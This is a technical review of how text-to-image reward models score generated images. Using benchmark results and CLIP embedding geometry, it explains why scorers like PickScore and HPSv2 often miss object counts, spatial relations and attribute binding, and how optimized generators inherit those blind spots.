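# Relations, counts and secondary details that reward models miss, and what optimized generators neglect as a result

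## How a reward model steers a generator

A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns one number for how well the output responds to the prompt. Developers use these scores to improve generators, the models that produce images or text. They may generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score, or train the generator so that its outputs score higher. Most reward models learn from preference pairs, which are two outputs for the same prompt with a record of which one people preferred. The single score has to cover everything a person might want, from a pleasing picture to the right number of objects in it. Researchers have found that many reward models barely change the score when an output gets a count, a relation between objects or a lesser detail wrong, and a generator optimized against such a reward model may keep making those mistakes.

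Suppose a generator makes two images for the prompt "four stop signs to the left of a brown giraffe, white background". One is attractive, with fine light and texture, but has only three signs. The other is plain but matches the whole prompt. If the reward model scores the attractive image higher, a service that shows users only the top-scoring image will show them three signs, and a training run that rewards high scores will make such images more common.

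The prompt is invented, but generators do fail in these ways. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) compares samples from generators trained against different reward models. For "a photo of four stop signs", only the generator trained on the paper's own scorer produced four, with some distortions. When the prompt asked for a 2D vector logo on a white background, a generator trained on HPSv3, a widely used scorer, returned a photorealistic portrait on a black background. These are a few chosen samples, so they give little evidence of how common the failures are.

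### Learning a score from choices

Write $r(x,c)$ for the score of output $x$ given prompt $c$. People's choices don't come with scores attached, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer image $x_w$ to image $x_l$ according to the gap between their scores:

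$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Training adjusts the scorer's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(c,\,x_w,\,x_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)\big]$$

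where $x_w$ is now the image that people chose. Say an annotator chose the three-sign image, while the scorer currently puts the four-sign image ahead by 1. The loss on that pair is about 1.31, and the next training step raises the score of the three-sign image relative to its rival. Had the scorer already put the three-sign image ahead by 1, the loss would be about 0.31 and the correction much smaller. The record contains the choice and no reason for it, so the number of signs affects the score only as far as it helps to predict what people choose.

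Annotators' choices depend partly on their instructions. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, told annotators to prefer the image with more aesthetic appeal and fidelity, even if the other matches the prompt better. If the two look about equally good, the better match wins. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", for example, a cat with elf ears in place of horns ranks above a blurry image with structural faults. The three-sign image wins under this rule. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, also put fidelity above the match with the prompt for most tasks, but they made an exception for an image that clearly fits the text better and is only slightly worse in other respects. An annotator following their guide could reasonably pick the four-sign image. The same pair of images might therefore enter the two datasets with opposite labels.

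### Selection, reinforcement learning and gradients

The simplest use of a score leaves the generator as it is. In best-of-n selection, the generator makes $n$ candidates for a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score:

$$x^* = \underset{x_i \in \{x_1,\dots,x_n\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x_i,c)$$

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, used their scorer, PickScore, to choose among 100 images for each of 100 prompts. They made each set from 5 random starting points and 20 phrasings of the prompt (one template added "award-winning, professional, highly detailed"). Human raters preferred PickScore's choice to that of CLIP, an untuned image-text matching model, in 71.3% of cases. In the examples the researchers looked through, PickScore's choices were typically both prettier and closer to the prompt. But when they examined pairs of images on which PickScore and CLIP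 disagreed, PickScore often gave the higher score to the more attractive image, which was sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

Selection costs $n$ generations for every request. Reinforcement learning moves the cost into training by changing the generator itself. With $p_\theta$ for the generator under training and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the starting version, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \mathcal{D},\; x \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

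The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the distribution of outputs moves away from the starting one, and $\beta$ sets its weight. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted GRPO, a group-relative method, to a current family of image generators. Such methods make a group of images for each prompt and turn each score into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Training then makes images with positive advantages more probable and images with negative advantages less so.

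When Liu and colleagues trained a generator on PickScore without the KL penalty, image quality did not drop but the variety of the images collapsed. The penalty limits that sort of drift by rewarding closeness to the starting generator, counting errors included, so it does not push the generator to draw four signs instead of three when a prompt asks for four.

A third route, available when the scorer is a neural network, is to compute how each small change to the image would change the score and pass that gradient back into the generator. Xu and colleagues call their version ReFL. Their generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over 40 steps. ReFL runs the process to a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished image from there, scores the prediction, and carries the gradient back through the scorer into the generator's weights. It starts this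 late because every image scores low up to about step 15, and the scores generally separate good images from bad ones only after step 30. Using the last step alone made training very unstable. *ReNO* (2024) describes a variant that optimizes the starting noise for a single image.

Steering a generator with gradients requires a differentiable scorer. Selection and reinforcement learning need only the score, so an object detector or a hand-written rule can supply it too. All three methods risk what *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines as reward hacking, where optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true goal makes results worse by that goal.

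### Where image scores come from

Most image scorers start from a model that already relates pictures to words. The oldest common choice is CLIP, which has one encoder for text and another for images. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and the score is the inner product of the two vectors times a constant $T$:

$$r(x,c) = E_{\mathrm{txt}}(c)\cdot E_{\mathrm{img}}(x)\cdot T$$

PickScore and HPSv2 are both CLIP models fine-tuned on human preferences. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on 583,747 examples from people making images for themselves in a web app, and Wu and colleagues trained HPSv2 on 645,090 comparisons by hired annotators. Both teams write their loss differently from the one above, but it is equivalent when one image is clearly preferred. Both models encode the image and the prompt independently, each as a vector, so a detail missing from either vector cannot affect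 the score.

ImageReward starts from BLIP, another image-text model. It combines image and text features through cross-attention, which lets the processing of one draw on the other, and a small network then computes the score. Xu and colleagues trained it on 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.

Newer scorers build on vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also take images as input. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, attached a small output network to the VLM Qwen2-VL and trained on 1.17 million comparisons. Their network outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score. To predict which of two images is preferred, it averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both images' spreads. This is meant to reduce the effect of unreliable labels. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) introduced UnifiedReward, built on LLaVA-OneVision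 7B, with a second version on Qwen2.5-VL. UnifiedReward writes its rating as text. According to Su and colleagues, it can give only whole-number ratings when it judges one image at a time, which makes its scores coarser than a continuous output.

VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), involves no training on preferences. It asks a VLM, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.", with the prompt in place of "{text}", and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". The LAION Aesthetic Predictor, by contrast, takes only the image as input, as *ReNO* notes, so it could not give the plain image of four signs a higher score for having four.

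### Checking what the prompt asked for

A prompt makes several requirements, each of which can be checked separately. A count is the number of a given object, such as stop signs. A relation is how things in the prompt stand to one another, such as "to the left of", "under" or "chasing". Attribute binding means attaching each property to the right object. "A red mug with black liquid" and "a black mug with red liquid" use the same words, and an image can contain a mug, a liquid and both colours but have the colours swapped. Secondary content is whatever a prompt asks for besides its main subject, such as the background, the style, minor objects and later clauses. A requirement that has little or no effect on a scorer's output is an unscored property for that scorer, however much the user wants it.

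Researchers need a check that doesn't depend on the reward model to tell whether an image meets such requirements. Most of this work uses *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a benchmark of 553 prompts built from templates for six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colours, position, and attribute binding with two objects of different colours. The objects come from 80 everyday categories, the counts are 2, 3 or 4, and the positions are left, right, above and below.

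An object detector first outlines each object it finds and assigns it a confidence score. Objects scoring above 0.3 count as present. For counting tasks the threshold is 0.9, because the detector tends to report extra low-confidence objects when an image contains several of the same kind. The number of detections must equal the number in the prompt. For position, the program compares the centres of the two outlines and requires a minimum distance between them, so that overlapping objects don't pass as "left" or "above". For colour, it crops the image to one object, paints the background grey, and has CLIP choose among the candidate colours. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. The overall score is the average of the pass rates on the six tasks.

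Ghosh and colleagues compared these verdicts with human annotations of 1,200 images. GenEval's verdicts matched the annotators' 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIP's similarity score, with a separately tuned cut-off for each task, reached 80% agreement overall but trailed GenEval by 22 points on counting. GenEval's known weak spots are overlapping objects of the same kind, objects with holes, and clip art. It could test parts of the stop-sign prompt, but it has no test for a white background or any other setting or style. A successor, GenEval 2, dates from December 2025, according to a listing on Hugging Face.

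### Two causes of a wrong image

When an optimized generator draws three signs instead of the four requested, the generator may be unable to draw four, or the scorer may not rate four above three. An experiment by Su and colleagues helps separate these causes. For each GenEval prompt, they generated one set of 50 images and had different scorers choose from it. With the generator SD-Turbo, the images HPSv2 chose were correct 57.9% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the team's own scorer, which had extra training on counts, relations and attribute binding. Because the scorers chose from the same images, the difference is entirely due to scoring. On at least about 7% of the prompts, the set contained a correct image but HPSv2 scored a wrong one higher.

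Generating more candidates helps little if the scorer cannot pick out the correct ones. With the stronger generator FLUX.1-Schnell, going from 4 candidates to 50 raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.6% when PickScore chose the image, and from 71.8% to 78.1% when the paper's own scorer did. The remaining failures are harder to attribute to the scorer or the generator, because it is unclear from these figures whether those candidate sets contained a correct image.

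Other results suggest that generators have much unused ability. *RAISE* (2026) reports a GenEval score of 0.94 without further training of the generator, by checking candidates against the prompt's requirements and refining them over several rounds. Because the procedure refines candidates as well as selecting among them, this score doesn't measure what sampling alone would achieve. Liu and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95% through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on GenEval's own checks. The generator could evidently learn to count and place objects once the reward depended on it.

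The remedy depends on whether the generator ever gets the detail right. If it never draws the four signs a prompt asks for, best-of-n selection has no correct image to select and reinforcement learning has no correct sample to reward, however good the scorer is. If it draws them one time in ten, a scorer that detects the count can rank those images highest.

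## Which errors image reward models fail to notice

A reward model can push a generator towards drawing four stop signs only if the fourth sign raises the score. This is hard to test by comparing the scores of a correct and an incorrect image generated from the same prompt, because the two images usually also differ in light, texture, style and stray distortions, any of which can determine which one scores higher.

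### Holding the image fixed

Su and colleagues make the problem explicit by splitting the score into two parts:

$$r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c), \qquad a(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'}\big[r(x,c')\big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the average score of image $x$ over many prompts, which reflects its general appeal. The remainder, $m(x,c)$, reflects how well the image fits this particular prompt. Suppose the attractive image with three signs has $a = 2.0$ and $m = 0.5$, while the plain image with four has $a = 1.0$ and $m = 1.2$. The missing sign does lower the score, but the totals are 2.5 and 2.2, so the scorer still ranks the wrong image higher. If the image with four signs were also the more attractive one, a scorer that ignored counts altogether would rank the pair correctly. Accuracy on pairs of generated images therefore doesn't reliably show whether a scorer responds to counts.

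The shared-image test keeps one image and changes the caption. A photograph of four stop signs might come with a correct caption $c_w$, "four stop signs", and a wrong caption $c_l$, "three stop signs". The general appeal of the photograph is the same in both scores and cancels:

$$P(c_w \succ c_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,c_w) - r(x,c_l)\big) = \sigma\big(m(x,c_w) - m(x,c_l)\big)$$

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct caption scores higher, and guessing gives 50%.

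This measure treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 3. When a system selects among generated images, the slightest difference in appeal would outweigh a lead of 0.01, so high accuracy on a type of error doesn't guarantee that the error lowers the score enough to change which image is selected. Accuracy near 50% does mean that the scorer is almost no help with that type of error. The wrong caption also has to read as naturally as the right one, because if a scorer tends to give one wording a higher score whatever the picture, that tendency stays in $m$.

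### Accuracy by type of error

Su and colleagues built their pairs from existing tests of image understanding. SugarCrepe alters a correct caption by adding an object or attribute, replacing one, or swapping attributes between objects. CV-Bench contributes questions about spatial relations and counts, which the team rewrote as captions. WhatsUp covers an object's position within the frame ("in the top-left") and relative to another object ("A is above B"). CountBench covers numbers up to ten.

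*Winoground* (2022) is the hardest to guess from wording alone. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that describe the same things in different arrangements, and each caption is correct for one of the images. A scorer that always favoured one caption would get one image right and the other wrong. The original scoring gives credit only when a model gets both halves of an item right. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) explains that chance is therefore 1/4 for choosing captions, 1/4 for choosing images, and 1/6 for doing both. Su and colleagues score each image separately, where chance is 50%, so their percentages aren't comparable with the original ones.

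The table gives the accuracy of each scorer in percent.

| Test | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 | VQAScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 55.4 | 56.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 66.9 | 72.9 | 75.9 |
| SugarCrepe, added | 89.9 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 79.9 | 92.3 | 92.1 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced | 85.4 | 88.4 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 78.2 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped | 71.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 86.1 | 85.0 |
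| CV-Bench, relations | 53.5 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 48.9 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 69.2 |
| WhatsUp, positions | 48.9 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 85.9 | 84.6 | 74.9 |
| CV-Bench, counts | 57.8 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 59.5 |
| CountBench | 82.6 | 63.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 66.0 | 71.8 |

CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 usually score a caption lower when it mentions something that isn't in the picture. Their accuracy on positions and relations, however, is within four points of chance. If a photograph shows a mug to the left of a plate, a caption that puts the mug on the right outscores the correct one about half the time.

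Swapped attributes fall in between. ImageReward gets 83.9% of SugarCrepe's swaps right but only 56.8% on Winoground, though both tests rearrange a caption's contents. This is possibly because a swap often produces an unlikely description, which a scorer could mark down without checking the picture, whereas both Winoground captions are true of some image. According to *Why is Winoground Hard?*, some Winoground items also require non-literal reasoning, and others involve symbolic material such as children's drawings.

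The three scorers built on VLMs do much better on relations, at 69% to 86% on the two spatial tests. They improve little on CV-Bench's counts, where none of the seven scorers reaches 64%. HPSv3 is the weakest of the seven on added and replaced objects, despite its size and much larger set of preference pairs. The items can be answered, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM without preference training, gets 98.3% on added objects and 97.0% on WhatsUp when asked whether the picture is a good image of the caption. Preference training seems to make VLMs somewhat worse at spotting such errors. Counting is hard even for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gets 70.5% on CV-Bench's counts.

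A scorer can predict people's choices without detecting these errors. On held-out preference pairs from ImageReward's dataset, HPSv2 agrees with the annotators 65.7% of the time, close to HPSv3's 66.8%, even though HPSv2 is at chance on positions. VQAScore is far better on positions but agrees with the annotators only 56.8% of the time. A developer who compared scorers only by preference accuracy would pick HPSv2 over VQAScore and wouldn't learn that HPSv2 ignores left and right.

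### Why CountBench scores are higher

CountBench and CV-Bench's counting questions must differ in something besides difficulty. If CountBench were just an easier test of the same skill, every scorer should do better on it and the better counters should stay ahead. CLIP gets 82.6% on CountBench and 57.8% on CV-Bench's counts, and HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore also score more than 20 points higher on CountBench. VQAScore, the best of the seven scorers on CV-Bench's counts, scores only 2.6 points higher on CountBench, where it comes second to last.

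The size of the error could matter. A scorer with only a rough sense of quantity can distinguish four chairs from nine, but distinguishing four from three requires something closer to counting. Such scorers would do better on a test whose wrong captions were further from the true count.

Caption familiarity is another possible explanation. CV-Bench's captions were rewritten from questions such as "How many chairs are in the image?" and may be unlike any in CLIP's training data. CLIP was trained on images paired with their captions, so when a number often goes with a type of picture, as in "a set of six glasses", it could match the phrase to that type of picture without counting. This would fit the large gains of CLIP and its two descendants, PickScore and HPSv2, but it explains HPSv3 less well because HPSv3 is built on a VLM. Rewording the captions of both tests in the same style and varying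 the distance between the right and wrong numbers could help separate the explanations.

For image generation, CV-Bench is probably the safer guide. GenEval's prompts specify two, three or four objects, and when a generator gets the count wrong, it is often off by one. A rough estimate of quantity would not reliably distinguish three stop signs from four.

### Pairs of generated images

Reward models compare generated images for one prompt, so photographs with altered captions don't closely match their task. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested scorers on pairs of generated images for the same prompt, drawn from the Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and ImageReward preference datasets. A VLM selected pairs in which the image people had preferred lacked a given type of error and the other image had it, and people then reviewed every selected pair. The resulting alignment set has 250 pairs for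 objects, 229 for attributes, 115 for actions, 75 for spatial relations and 55 for counts.

A scorer is correct only if it rates the right image higher by more than a set margin, and smaller differences count as ties. Chen and colleagues report accuracy both with ties counted as errors and with ties excluded. They also built quality pairs, which contrast a clean image with a blurred or distorted one.

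| Scorer | Alignment, ties as errors (%) | Alignment, ties left out (%) | Quality, ties left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| ImageReward | 50.9 | 64.7 | 81.8 |
| PickScore | 58.8 | 64.6 | 89.6 |
| HPSv2.1 | 47.3 | 70.1 | 93.5 |
| LAION Aesthetic Predictor | 32.4 | 52.7 | 92.5 |

The three scorers trained on preferences detect blur and distortion far more reliably than a mismatch with the prompt. The quality pairs may simply be easier, since the researchers damaged those images on purpose. The column that counts ties as errors also reflects the size of the lead, which the shared-image test leaves out. HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, is the most accurate of the five on alignment when it separates two images clearly, but many of its leads are tiny. With ties left out, the large VLMs of the time did no better on alignment, with Gemini Ultra at 69.0% and GPT-4o at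 62.5%.

The way Chen and colleagues chose the pairs probably inflates the scorers' accuracy. In every alignment pair, the correct image is also the one that people preferred overall, so a scorer can pick it for its looks. This procedure tends to leave out pairs in which the prettier image is wrong, like the three attractive stop signs. The LAION predictor provides a partial check because it never sees the prompt. It scored 52.7%, which suggests that looks alone, as it measures them, do little to identify the correct image. But PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward learned from these same three datasets and may better predict what appealed to those annotators.

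*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 metrics with human ratings on 2,400 images from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts about attributes, relations and numbers. It reports the rank correlation between each metric's scores and the ratings, where 1 means that the metric orders the images exactly as people do and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. For texture, the correlation was 0.73 for ImageReward and 0.52 for PickScore. For spatial relations (left, right, above and below), ImageReward fell to 0.39 and PickScore to 0.30, while VQAScore had the highest correlation at 0.53. For numbers, ImageReward had 0.48, PickScore 0.34 and CLIP 0.22. No metric was best in every category, and the two computed from the image alone stayed below 0.2 throughout.

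ImageReward's correlation of 0.39 on spatial prompts seems to conflict with its chance-level results on photographs. The likely reason is that the 0.39 was measured on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and other methods of that generation, which often left an object out. An image with no cube presumably gets a low human rating for "a cube on a sphere", and a reward model can also score it low for the missing cube without detecting where anything is. A correlation over whole images can't show which fault lowered the score. In the photographs, all the objects are present and only their arrangement is in question.

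Current generators leave out fewer objects, so a larger share of their remaining errors should be ones that scorers miss. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) scored 307,772 images from four strong open models (Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2-dev, HiDream and ZImage) with both PickScore and GenEval 2, which checks a prompt's requirements one at a time. When they compared pairs of images made for the same prompt, the two methods ranked the pair in the same order 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, depending on the generator. Unrelated methods would agree half the time.

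That is a very weak link, though part of the weakness may come from the checker, GenEval 2, which derives graded scores from a VLM's probabilities. When two images both meet every requirement, or both fail in the same way, minor differences in those probabilities determine which ranks higher, and even an ideal scorer would agree with that ranking only about half the time. Such pairs are probably not rare, since Yu and Lu found that FLUX.2-dev averaged at least 0.95 out of 1 on 18.8% of GenEval 2's own prompts. A fairer test would measure agreement only on pairs where one image is clearly more correct, and that agreement could well be higher.

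Yu and Lu also found that PickScore's scores clustered near the maximum. They averaged between 0.887 and 0.907 for each of the four generators, with a standard deviation below 5% of the average. GenEval 2 scores averaged 0.734 to 0.829, with a standard deviation of 18% to 23% of the average. Yu and Lu conclude that PickScore gives reinforcement learning too little signal. The clustering alone doesn't establish this, because group-relative training rescales the scores within each group, which enlarges small differences to the usual size. Those differences are useful only if they track correctness, and the agreement figures suggest that they mostly don't. The generator would therefore be learning largely from whatever else separates the images.

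People's votes have a milder form of the same weakness. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) grades 11 commercial generators on 310 long prompts, using a checklist of about 30 yes/no questions for each prompt. Recraft V4 came fourth on the checklists but 29th on a public leaderboard where users vote between images. HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th on the leaderboard but tenth of the 11 on the checklists. The rank correlation between the two orders works out to about 0.65, which is stronger than the paper suggests when it calls the public rank a weak proxy for faithfulness to the prompt. The votes also cover the whole range of users' prompts, while the checklists cover only unusually demanding ones. Reward models trained on such votes get some information about correctness, mixed with a good deal about appearance.

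### From photographs to generated images

It is partly an open question whether a scorer's failures on photographs predict its failures on generated images. Su and colleagues tested the same scorers on both. The table shows each scorer's shared-image average beside its results in their best-of-50 experiment.

| Scorer | Average over the eight shared-image tests (%) | Correct choices, SD-Turbo (%) | Correct choices, FLUX.1-Schnell (%) |
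|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 63.8 | 60.0 | 71.6 |
| HPSv2 | 66.3 | 57.9 | 71.8 |
| CLIP | 68.2 | 57.3 | 75.7 |
| ImageReward | 68.5 | 61.2 | 74.9 |
| HPSv3 | 76.5 | 62.4 | 75.5 |
| UnifiedReward | 77.2 | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| VQAScore | 79.2 | 61.1 | 75.3 |

The columns are only loosely related. Their rank correlation is about 0.6 for SD-Turbo and 0.5 for FLUX.1-Schnell, and with seven scorers either could be due to chance. CLIP is the oddest case, as it was the worst of the seven at choosing SD-Turbo's images but the best at choosing FLUX.1-Schnell's, even though it did no better than chance on positions. GenEval uses CLIP to check colours, which may help CLIP a little, but that would apply to both generators. Many of the gaps are also small, and one percentage point is only five or six of GenEval's 553 prompts.

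Two versions of the team's scorer allow a more controlled comparison. Both trained on the same preference pairs, and one also trained on shared-image pairs. The extra training raised average accuracy on the shared-image tests from 78.4% to 85.3%, and on MJ-Bench's alignment pairs from 62.4% to 68.0%. It also helped on actions, which none of the added pairs had targeted. Skill gained from altered captions therefore carries over to generated images to some extent. The 8.9-point gain on MJ-Bench's counting pairs amounts to only about five more pairs judged correctly, because the set is so small.

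The pattern of errors carried over less well. The version without the extra training scored 93.7% on SugarCrepe's added objects and 59.0% on CV-Bench's counts, but on MJ-Bench it did better on counts (66.1%) than on objects (61.0%). The small number of counting pairs could explain some of this difference, as could the overlap between the correct image and the preferred one. Accuracy on photographs does not reliably predict how often a scorer will miss a particular error.

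In the shared-image test, a scorer chooses between captions for an image, but in selection and reinforcement learning it has to choose between images for a caption. The models that *Winoground* tested in 2022 were much worse at choosing images than captions. The best model trailed people by about 50 points in choosing captions, and every model scored below chance in choosing images, while people did only slightly worse with images than with captions. This suggests that shared-image accuracy may overstate how well a scorer ranks a generator's outputs, although the models tested were not reward models.

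A closer test would change only one detail in a generated image. Chen and colleagues used inpainting, which redraws a chosen region of a picture, to make the distorted images for their quality pairs. The same method could remove one of four stop signs. The two images would then be almost equally polished, so the difference in their scores would show how much the fourth sign affects the score.

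## Why text-image encoders lose relations, counts and later details

CLIP and the two scorers fine-tuned from it, PickScore and HPSv2, do no better than chance at telling left from right. Much of this is probably due to how CLIP computes a score and the data it was trained on.

### Two vectors and the angle between them

CLIP's image and text vectors, called embeddings, have several hundred numbers each. CLIP scales both to length 1, so the inner product that serves as its score is the cosine of the angle between them. Training uses large batches of images with their captions, 32,768 pairs at a time in the original model. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

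$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling factor. The loss is low when the image's own caption scores well above the other captions in the batch. A matching term compares each caption with all the images. Researchers call this contrastive training.

A training batch might include a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, while the other captions describe a wedding, a pair of running shoes and a beach. An encoder that only registers which words a caption contains will rank the right caption first. Word order would matter if the batch also contained "blue cube and red sphere", but that almost never happens.

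Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculates how little the loss depends on such pairings. The analysis uses a simpler loss, in which each image comes with its own caption and one wrong caption. If the right caption leads by $m$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A scorer that ignores word order gives a caption and its swap the same score, so $m = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. A scorer that gets the pairing right by a wide margin has a loss near zero. This difference arises only when the wrong caption uses the same words as the right one. Write $\pi$ for the chance that it is a deliberate swap, and $\pi_{\mathrm{impl}}$ for the chance that a randomly drawn caption happens to have the same words. The most that a scorer can gain by getting pairings right is then

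$$(\pi + \pi_{\mathrm{impl}})\log 2$$

plus a term that becomes tiny when unrelated captions are easy to rule out. If one sample in 10,000 has such a caption, the gain is at most about 0.00007. Getting every pairing backwards would cost only about $\pi$ times the average lead, so training does little to correct a model that systematically favours the swapped caption. The original CLIP compares each image with thousands of wrong captions instead of one. That raises the odds of including a swap, but captions from the web rarely come in such pairs.

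Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested CLIP on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple coloured shapes. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped, and it was right 56% of the time. On two sets of rendered animals, it scored 51% and 50%. By this test, CLIP is close to a "bag-of-words" model, which treats a caption as an unordered collection of words.

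### The geometric argument

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better training could not solve the problem, because no arrangement of unit vectors can do everything a scorer needs. They set four conditions:

- **Categories:** an image is more similar to the name of an object in it than to the name of an absent one, and images of the same object stay closer to each other than to images of other objects.
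- **Attribute binding:** a picture of a red car is closer to "red" than a picture of a black car is, and swapping the colours of two objects changes the image's vector.
- **Space:** moving an object, or changing how two objects are related, changes the vector, and images that share a relation are closer than images that don't.
- **Negation:** "not x" is less similar to "x" than to any other text, and "not x" and "not y" are more similar to each other than "x" and "y" are, since both are true of almost everything.

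The paper's claim is that a space meeting the condition on categories cannot meet any of the others. For binding, the derivation starts with an image of two objects, $x$ and $y$. Kang and colleagues look for the vector that is as similar as possible to the vectors of $x$ and $y$ and as dissimilar as possible to those of all other objects. If the object vectors are spread evenly enough to add up to about zero, the best choice points along the sum:

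$$\mathbf{i}(x,y) = \frac{\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)}{\lVert \mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\rVert}$$

Next they add an attribute $a$, such as red. A red cube has to stay close to other cubes, so the attribute can shift the vector only slightly, and the shift should be towards the text vector $\mathbf{t}(a)$:

$$\mathbf{i}(x_a) = (1-\delta)\,\mathbf{i}(x) + p\,\mathbf{t}(a)$$

Here $\delta$ is small. If the attribute is equally typical of both objects, $p$ is the same for both. With a second attribute $b$, whose weight is $q$, the picture of both objects becomes

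$$\mathbf{i}(x_a,y_b) \;\propto\; (1-\delta)\big(\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\big) + p\,\mathbf{t}(a) + q\,\mathbf{t}(b) \;\propto\; \mathbf{i}(x_b,y_a)$$

If an encoder represents a picture by adding up vectors for the colours and shapes in it, a red cube with a blue sphere gets the same vector as a blue cube with a red sphere. The sum doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape, so any caption matches both pictures equally well.

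For spatial relations, the paper adds a small component for the arrangement and shows that, in a case with three images, this component must satisfy contradictory conditions. For negation, it derives $\mathbf{t}(\neg x) = -\mathbf{t}(x)$. Flipping the signs of both vectors leaves their inner product unchanged, so "not x" and "not y" can be no more similar than "x" and "y". The proofs don't cover counting.

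The contradiction depends on placing each scene at the plain sum of its parts. The condition on categories requires only that objects in the picture rank above absent ones, and many other vectors achieve that. Suppose $s$ is the sum scaled to length 1, and $b$ is a direction perpendicular to all the object vectors. Let the image of the red cube and blue sphere and its correct caption both lie along $s + 0.3b$, and let the swapped caption lie along $s - 0.3b$. After scaling to length 1, the correct caption has a similarity of 1 with the image and the swapped one about 0.83, while the objects rank exactly as before. Lo proves more generally that vectors can satisfy a restated version of the conditions, and that scenes with $k$ objects need as few as $2k$ dimensions for this, while CLIP has hundreds.

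### Pairings that the score does not use

Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether a trained CLIP model's embeddings record which colour belongs to which object. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the embeddings while the model stays fixed. A probe for cubes, for example, had to predict the cube's colour from the embedding of the whole scene. Guessing among eight colours gives 12% accuracy. On combinations of colour and shape that were not in their training data, the probes reached 96% for CLEVR images and 100% for captions. If a picture and its colour-swapped version had the same embedding, a probe could at best guess between the two colours. Accuracy on images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, while accuracy on text stayed above 80%.

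The researchers then multiplied every text embedding by one matrix $A$, so that the score became $E_{\mathrm{img}}(x)\cdot A\,E_{\mathrm{txt}}(c)$. They trained only $A$, on captions with swapped attributes. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on new CLEVR scenes, from 50% to 94% on the harder of the two animal sets, and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions for real photographs.

Both 2025 papers report that CLIP's scores hardly change after a swap, but their explanations conflict. Kang and colleagues wrote that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings could not give the space the properties it lacks. The matrix $A$ is such a re-projection, and it largely works for attribute binding, so the proof's collapse into a single vector doesn't describe trained CLIP models. A weaker version of the argument may still hold, since the matrix made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects. The result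 also doesn't automatically extend to left and right. Training on attribute swaps hardly changed spatial accuracy, which improved only when the training included spatial examples.

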